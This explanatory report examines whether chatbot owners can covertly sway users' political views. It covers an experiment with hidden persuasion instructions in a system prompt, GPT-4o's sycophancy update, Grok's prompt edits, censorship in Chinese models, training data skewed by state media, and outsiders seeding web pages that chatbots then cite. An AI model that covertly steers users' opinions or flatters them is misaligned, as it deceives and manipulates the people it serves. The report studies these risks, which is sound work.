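The records needed to train a scorer are easier to get than they might seem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, doesn't allow its researchers to share most transcripts, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models. But paying participants for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost only about £100,000 at £12 an hour, the rate in the later experiments. A chatbot company already has far more conversations than this, although it would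 still have to find out whether they had changed anyone's mind.

Owners gain more of an advantage from deciding what their models refuse to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if two rival campaigns both rely on the best model, its owner could tilt the contest by letting it argue for only one of them. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, so selective refusal is technically possible. Good open-weight models weaken this power, because the other campaign could use one and lose only a few points of persuasiveness.

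An AI company's larger advantage is still its audience. Every experiment described here paid people to take part, and a campaign with an excellent chatbot would have to find voters willing to talk politics with it for ten minutes. OpenAI and Google already have users, but few of them ask about politics, so a company that wanted to reach the rest would have to raise the subject itself. If it did so covertly, it might lose most of the effect. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

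## Can a company covertly shift its users' views through its chatbot?

A company can probably shift its users' views covertly, but only slightly if all it does is hide an instruction in the system prompt. Velez and colleagues studied 1,422 American voters whose chatbot discreetly argued against their own view of a universal basic income for eight weeks, and measured a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss the subject that the chatbot was slanting, and the effect was five times as large. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on what users choose to talk about.

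### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to offer them a new AI assistant. It had web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and people who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. The 4,423 people who enrolled spent the first four weeks using it for small tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their trust in it rose over that time from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

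The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. In the first, 1,422 users got the covert version. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The hidden instruction assigned the assistant the opposite position on basic income from the user's, or a random side if the user was neutral. When a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, the assistant was to explain the idea and add a sentence or two arguing for its side, "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this only once per conversation, and not at all if no suitable moment came up. The models used were DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a pilot with different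 participants, a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home screen. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered the topic at least once, but the assistant had raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

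The final survey asked three questions about basic income. The shift was 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If the chatbot had no effect, a result this large would turn up about one time in 40 under the test the researchers had registered in advance. Velez and colleagues compare the shift to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate, which political scientists also regard as small. Weekly surveys that asked only one of the three questions showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign of one building up.

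### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as a process with two steps. A voter must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. In simplified form:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who do

A survey experiment pays people to receive the message, so it measures only the second step, persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what the first step, getting people to receive the message, would cost a political campaign. In their experiments, conversations with Claude were about as persuasive as videos made by people. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still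 about 5 points higher a month later.

Getting people into such a conversation was the hard part. The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook-style ads through Meta, and 55 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot. With 5 cents of computing for each conversation, that comes to $3.68 per person. If 5 in every 100 of these people change their minds for good, the cost per persuaded voter is:

$3.68 / 0.05 = about $74

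Offering people a dollar to take part cut the cost to $53, and hiring them through a survey website cut it to $48. The estimate for ordinary video ads was $100.

The comparison favors chatbots because the researchers assumed that all of a chatbot's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, but only 1% of the ads' effect would. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about the ads. The median estimate, 14%, would cut the cost of the ads to about $7 per vote, making them far cheaper than any of the chatbots. Recruitment would also run out of people willing to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad with the dollar offer, 73 wrote two or more messages. If the ad reached 130 million Americans and the same share responded, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

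These costs fall on outsiders, since AI companies already have an audience. But a company's users receive a political message only if the conversation gives the chatbot an opportunity to raise one. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, this limited the share of people who received the message, even though the researchers controlled the whole product.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

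Many people in the covert group received nothing, which might seem enough to explain the small effect. It isn't. Among people who finished the experiment, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did after an open conversation, the average effect would have been:

0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

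The measured effect was less than a fifth of that. Dividing it by 0.51 gives the effect on those who did receive an argument, which the researchers put at 0.068, so acceptance was weak too. The division assumes that the instruction could change attitudes only through those conversations.

The experiment found no sign that having more persuasive conversations shifted people's views further. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction, to estimate how often that person gave the assistant an opening to persuade. The third of the group with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This is weak evidence about heavy exposure, because even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight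 weeks.

Acceptance was weak probably partly because the messages were short. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in open ones. The covert messages also interrupted a conversation about something else, and the arguments against basic income tended to start with concessions about its benefits.

The effect of covert remarks may also fade with time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect on those who received an argument was about 0.14. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and people who talk about the economy on the day of a survey may differ from the rest. If the pattern is real, a company that saved its remarks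 for the last days of a campaign would shift views more than the eight-week average suggests.

The side experiment is the best evidence that covert persuasion can work. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave half of the enrolled users a chatbot with secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half one with instructions to be balanced. They then paid people to discuss social media with it. The results line up like this:

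| Form of persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert remarks on basic income, whole group | 0.034 |
| Covert remarks, people who received an argument | 0.068 |
| Covert remarks, people who received an argument and had an opening within the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covert slant in a set conversation about social media | 0.17 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

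The rows cover different subjects, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, when people were already talking about the relevant subject, a chatbot that hid its aim had nearly half the effect of one that argued openly. Hiding the aim seems to weaken the effect less than having to fit the argument into a remark about something else.

Part of the shift in the side experiment was in factual beliefs. Users of the slanted chatbot became less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations. The chatbot was also instructed to phrase its web searches so that they turned up studies of social media's benefits, and to cite those studies. Three weeks after the first survey, the index of all five questions was still 0.10 standard deviations higher. By nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect was too small to detect.

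### What users noticed

Even the restrained version of covert persuasion made users see the product slightly less favorably. Compared with users of the ordinary assistant, the covert group rated theirs 0.12 standard deviations more biased and 0.13 more likely to be trying to persuade them. Their willingness to recommend it to a friend and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.11 standard deviations lower. These differences are small, at 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. By comparison, people rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a conversation about autumn.

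During the experiment, the covert group did not use the assistant detectably less or report trusting it less. This is only weak evidence that a company could do the same without driving customers away, because the weekly payment gave participants a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have. On the other hand, participants had read in the consent form that they might see persuasive material, so they may have been more watchful than ordinary customers.

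Suspicion of a chatbot also directly weakens its power to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed toward the party they opposed. The strongest warning came with a photograph of Sam Altman beside a politician from that party.

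Without a warning, the conversation reduced people's agreement with the claim by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely gave up their belief fell from 34% to 22%. Transcripts suggest that the warned participants stayed engaged, as they wrote more and argued back more. Afterwards, they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

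So perceiving bias makes people harder to persuade, but only somewhat. Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after a warning far blunter than the faint impression of bias in the covert experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison also did not warn any participants that ChatGPT favoured their own party. A company that nudged people toward views popular on their own side might arouse less suspicion.

### From a small shift to changed votes

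A small average effect can still matter in a close election, because it applies to so many people. In the imagined ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of covert persuasion would change the vote by 1 percentage point. Suppose that an election has 10 million voters, that 40% of them use the same assistant, and that a net 1% of those users switch sides:

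10,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 40,000 changed votes

Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. That would overturn a result of 50.3% to 49.7% but not one of 50.5% to 49.5%.

However, the estimate of 1 point is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 64,000 votes lost to 148,000 gained in this example. The interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that covert persuasion would change any votes. The evidence for a shift in attitudes is somewhat stronger, because three questions with five possible answers can detect small changes that a single yes-or-no vote misses.

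The example also assumes that the chatbot pushes everyone the same way, which the experiment did not test. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's own view, so it pushed 903 people away from basic income and 519 toward it. A company that did this to a whole electorate would gain little, because the two shifts would largely cancel out. To win a vote, it would have to push everyone the same way, but people who already agreed would have no vote to switch. If half of the 4 million users already agreed with the company, a 1-point effect on the other half would switch 20,000 votes and change the margin by 0.4 points. The company might also keep some supporters from drifting away or persuade them to turn out, but the experiment provides no figures for either.

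The effect may also depend on which way the chatbot pushes. It was 0.057 standard deviations for opponents pushed toward basic income and 0.022 for supporters pushed away from it. Arguments in favour were easier for the models to slip in, appearing in 3.0 conversations per person compared with 1.8 for arguments against. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and it may not carry over to other policies, but a company can't assume that its chatbot will argue both sides of a question equally well.

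All of these figures concern a policy on which few Americans have firm views. The researchers chose it for that reason, and they expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The best figures on ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

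Other counts of political conversations depend on what counts as political. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data Anthropic released for April and May, which gives each conversation one main subject. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 0.7% of conversations mentioned the midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion, while everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%. A company that wanted to slip in remarks about abortion would therefore have had far fewer natural openings than the researchers had for basic income.

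Politics takes up more of people's chatbot conversations around elections. Free Systems found that a primary election raised the political share of conversations in a state by about 20%. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity rose from under 0.5% of the use of Anthropic's products to just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 US election. The rise in 2026 was much larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share for elections. A persuasive effect that day would have had no time to fade before people voted.

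Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests with little publicity, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Voters also tend to know least about these contests, so they would have less information to weigh against a slanted answer.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude for help with a mayoral primary. She described herself as a liberal Democrat and wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the final round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city councillor. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone at Anthropic had slanted the answer, and she had asked for a tactical recommendation. But she had raised the subject herself and wanted to hear the answer, advantages that the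 covert chatbot mostly lacked.

Requests like hers are a small share of conversations, but they add up across millions of users. If the 4 million users in the earlier example each have ten conversations a week, one in 10,000 conversations would mean 4,000 requests for voting advice each week, and 0.51% would mean about 200,000 conversations about elections. These totals assume that people use other chatbots as they use Claude, most often for work and school. People who bring up politics may also be the most politically engaged, the group whose views Velez and colleagues expect to be the hardest to change.

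### Slants that nobody intended

A chatbot can influence users' views without any secret instruction. Potter and colleagues' *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that models strongly favoured the Democrats before the 2024 US election. Voters then talked to the models, which had no instructions to persuade anyone. When a model's replies were more favourable to Joe Biden, his supporters and neutral voters tended to move further toward him. Trump's supporters tended to become less supportive of him even when the replies favoured Biden only subtly. The researchers thought a model built to intervene in elections could have a much larger effect.

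*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, but mainly because strong left-wing positions on some issues offset strong right-wing positions on others. In a randomised experiment, voters who discussed a policy with one of the models moved toward that model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. People who followed the news or cared about politics moved just as much as the rest.

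A company might therefore not need a hidden instruction. It could test several versions of a model before release, notice one whose answers favored the company's position on AI regulation, and release that one. The system prompt would contain no incriminating text, and the company could truthfully deny that it had told the model what to say.

Switching chatbots may offer less protection than it seems. *DeliberationBench* reports ten-minute conversations between ordinary people and six models on 12 subjects. People's beliefs changed in very similar ways whichever model they talked to, with no statistically significant overall differences between the models on any subject. If that holds up, competing companies may be unintentionally shifting their users' views in much the same direction. It would also mean that if one model's influence stood out from the rest, someone had probably steered it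 deliberately.

More recent work suggests that a model's slant depends partly on the user's prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) replaced one contested term with another without changing the substance of the question. This reversed the model's position in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Answers also shifted toward an ideology when the user mentioned it.

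*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a similar test with scripted users who differed only in their political identity. Each user revealed this identity in small talk, then asked about subjects such as abortion and Catalan independence. OpenAI's GPT gave opinions and adjusted them toward each user's views, while Google's Gemma almost always declined to take a position. Claude declined with most users and engaged more with conservatives, but did not adapt its answers to their views. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

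A chatbot that agrees with everyone hardens existing opinions but does little to move the whole population in one direction. That makes it a poor tool for winning a referendum, though it could still deepen divisions. Grok's pattern is different, because a model that adjusts its answers to suit only one camp could shift average opinion. The researchers measured only what the assistants wrote, so the size of any such shift in real readers' views is unknown.

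### What a more determined company could try

Velez and colleagues tested a single change to a system prompt. Post-training could make a model more persuasive, and it increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An increase of that size would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05 standard deviations. Training might increase the effect more by teaching the model to recognise opportunities to bring up the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that the assistant brought up basic income in only 11% of the conversations that gave it an opportunity.

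Slanted sources are a more serious possibility. The main experiment didn't alter the choice of sources, and the side experiment slanted both the searches and the arguments, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from each. A company that slanted only the sources might influence even people who distrust a chatbot's opinions but look at its citations.

Time might not help as much as one would expect. Suppose that covert remarks add 0.02 standard deviations every three weeks, and that 60% of the accumulated effect survives from one three-week period to the next, much as it did at first in the side experiment. The total then grows toward a ceiling:

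0.02 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.05 standard deviations

After eight weeks, the effect would be most of the way to its ceiling. This estimate is rough, and the fading in the side experiment slowed after the first few weeks, which would raise the ceiling. Years of use might also build trust that a two-month experiment cannot reproduce. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so how long that effect lasts is unknown.

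A company could also push a general outlook instead of one policy. The assistant could promote basic income only in conversations where it fit, whereas a chatbot with a broad leaning against regulation could express that leaning in answers about housing, medicine, energy or food. Small shifts on many subjects might add up to a change in which party people prefer, or they might leave party loyalty unchanged, as seven weeks of X's feed did. Nobody has tested which would happen. Users and outside auditors would also have more chances to notice a slant that appeared in so many answers.

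Finally, the company could have its chatbot argue harder. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led to a covert remark, generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction, and scored both sets with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. The gap was 0.76 when the openly persuasive reply brought up basic income, and there was no gap when it didn't, so the advocacy apparently made the replies less appealing.

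## Have those in control already altered what models tell people?

Owners, employees and governments have all changed what widely used models tell people. Some changes lasted only hours, while China's content rules have applied to its chatbots since 2023. No one appears to have measured whether any of these changes shifted public opinion.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok's replies about "white genocide" in May 2025 came from an edit to its system prompt. Musk's company xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with users' questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions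 for more than a day.

xAI said the edit had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. That earlier edit had shielded Musk and Donald Trump, according to Platformer. Outsiders can't verify that either edit was unauthorised. If both were, people at xAI got past its controls twice in about three months.

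When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk also publicly promised to "fix that by morning". The answer became "low fertility rates", one of his concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had new instructions to assume some information from the media was biased.

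Reporters at the New York Times measured how Grok's political answers shifted overall by asking it 41 questions under the different system prompts xAI had used between May and July 2025, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok didn't pick a side when asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left had been.

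By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A short instruction seems to be a fast but clumsy way to give a model particular opinions. The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses had none of these instructions, and its answers were much closer to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. This is good evidence that the tilt came mainly from the prompt rather than the model's training.

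On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said at first that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later said instead that a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company apologised and removed the old code, but on 15 July it restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

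Musk's opinions could also reach users without anyone writing them into the prompt. xAI explained that when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model had none and so searched for what Musk or the company had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt instructing the model to rely on its own analysis. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes both the explanation and the added line.

### Later Grok models and Grokipedia

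Changes between releases are harder to trace than changes to a prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compares the views on abortion that two versions of Grok gave to scripted users, on a scale from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 (least opposed). In February 2026, when Grok 3 took a position, it strongly accommodated users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3's answers to liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still accommodated conservatives, averaging 0.83 with the most conservative users.

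Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so the comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved the February conversations. The newer answers fit Musk's public statements, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training the model for something else.

xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. AI systems had cited it roughly 356,000 times by March 2026, so a slant in its articles can reach people who never visit the site. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. They used a classifier that estimates how likely a sentence's author is to support conservatives or liberals. Where Wikipedia says simply that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, for example,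 Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the difference between the two encyclopedias roughly followed this line:

rightward shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × conservatism of voting record

Voting records are scored from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For a politician at 0.5, the formula places Grokipedia's article 0.18 to the right of Wikipedia's, and for one at −0.5, it places the article 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' ideology and doesn't favour a party. But the formula also gives a shift to the right for a politician at zero, so the exaggeration isn't symmetrical. The classifier can't reliably distinguish a text that takes a side from one that describes a politician's positions.

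Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favoured candidates whom Musk had supported. Republicans in races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000 had an average shift of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence of favouritism. But with only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, the test could have missed a modest effect.

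### An update that flattered everyone

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour for far more people in April 2025, apparently without meaning to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

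By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem from its monitoring and users' feedback. Staff edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days. OpenAI's account does not include any measurement of how the flattery affected users' opinions or decisions.

The fault was in post-training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. A political slant that users found agreeable might pass the same checks. OpenAI has since promised to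 treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

### China's rules

Chinese law makes companies control their models' output. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

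The internet regulator also checks models after their release. It reported that during a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu describe this system and test its apparent results in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question in 100 separate conversations.

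When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan 60%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

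Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between the same model's answers in Chinese and English. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. These results make it less likely that the models' training text or their customers' tastes, rather than censorship, explain the difference. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. This suggests that the rules led to more refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules were the cause.

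DeepSeek's newer models still restrict what they say about Tiananmen and Taiwan. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 well-founded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests and that Taiwan is in practice independent. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of requests involving these claims and 96% of those involving harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China than with the harmless ones, so general caution about politics can't explain DeepSeek's low compliance on China.

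The earlier DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English on a test about Taiwan's sovereignty, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). That score might reflect a position the model absorbed from its training text. But when researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country, they got an error message, which suggests that a filter outside the model had blocked the question.

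Counting refusals can understate this kind of control. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of Chinese-language answers to political requests, compared with 2% of English ones, avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels.

The language also affects how often a model repeats the official line. An evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the dangers of using DeepSeek. That evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese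 rival DeepSeek*. NIST belongs to a rival government, but researchers without that interest have found the same general pattern.

### Censorship outside China

Chinese state media also influence American models, although Beijing cannot give orders to the companies that make them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, matched 3.1 million documents in a public training dataset, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, to media coordinated by the Chinese state. The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further training on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than those of the original model.

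The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English ones in 84% of comparisons, and Claude Opus's in 88%. The results don't show that Beijing intended to influence American chatbots. Its control of the press predates them and could have this effect without any further effort.

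Osmonbekov also describes tests by Meta's independent Oversight Board, which asked ten models for criticism of leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Trump but none against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

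### Pressure from Washington

The US government has used its power as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of the models. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these requirements into contracts.

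Unlike China's rules, the order covers only federal purchases, and a company could satisfy it with a separate version for the government. But maintaining one model for everyone is cheaper, so the requirements could still affect the answers the public gets. The order also leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the developer's power over its model. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk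 Designation Upheld* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The majority accepted an argument about what Anthropic could do to its models. The same reasoning would apply to any developer that can alter a model its customers rely on, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. The dispute also gives other companies a reason to comply quietly when a government asks for a change.

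### Advertising

Advertising gives companies a reason to influence their models' answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that Perplexity began testing ads in 2024 and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later. Google and Amazon also show ads in their AI products. Sam Altman once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", but OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT and began doing so in February.

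The main concern in the essay is that a chatbot might recommend a hotel chain because the chain pays for each mention. Many ChatGPT users have suspected they were seeing paid placements, but the essay gives no confirmed case. OpenAI's rule that advertisers cannot alter answers would prevent such a deal if the company follows it. But OpenAI could drop that rule, or its ban on political ads.

Meta could likewise drop its promise not to use conversations about politics, religion or health to choose ads. Both companies themselves announced their use of conversations for advertising, and the uses they announced affect the material around a conversation, not the chatbot's answers. A secret payment for a recommendation would be much harder to discover, because a chatbot might recommend a sponsor's hotel anyway for its good reviews.

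### Outsiders in the 2026 midterms

People with no privileged access also changed chatbots' answers during the 2026 US midterm campaign, by publishing pages for the chatbots to find. When the Washington Post asked chatbots about the election, one site, the Ballot Brief, appeared in 22% of ChatGPT's answers and 75% of Copilot's. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes these results and explains that one man, a former marketing chief at the video platform Rumble, built the site with AI and controls it.

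The Post found numerous mistakes on the site, and Copilot repeated one of them, crediting a senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Werdmuller's title is an overstatement for ChatGPT, which cited the site in just over a fifth of its answers. The quoted findings also concern errors, while the suggestion of a right-wing slant rests on the owner's previous job. But the site reached voters through several chatbots without needing a large audience of its own.

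Candidates used the same method openly. Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, added questions and answers about himself to his website. A chatbot that had recommended his opponent then changed its answer in his favour, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). The research company Caucus AI found that text newly published on Wikipedia could appear in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later.

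A false story can spread in the same way. On 20 October a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. The next morning, Gemini, Copilot and Google's search summaries repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's summary cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

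The video's makers benefited from what researchers call a data void, a subject that doesn't yet have reliable information. It isn't clear that they were trying to reach chatbots. Outsiders like these depend on such gaps and lose their influence when better sources appear or a company excludes their pages. A company that controls a chatbot can change the answer even on a subject with thousands of reliable sources. The accounts of the Ballot Brief and the Talarico video don't measure whether either changed votes.

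### Changes that nobody noticed

There is very strong evidence that those who control a model can quickly change its answers. Their motives are less clear. Musk and the Chinese government have openly stated what they want, but a large change can also happen by mistake, as it did at OpenAI. None of these cases establishes that an American company secretly slanted a chatbot to win an election or pass a law.

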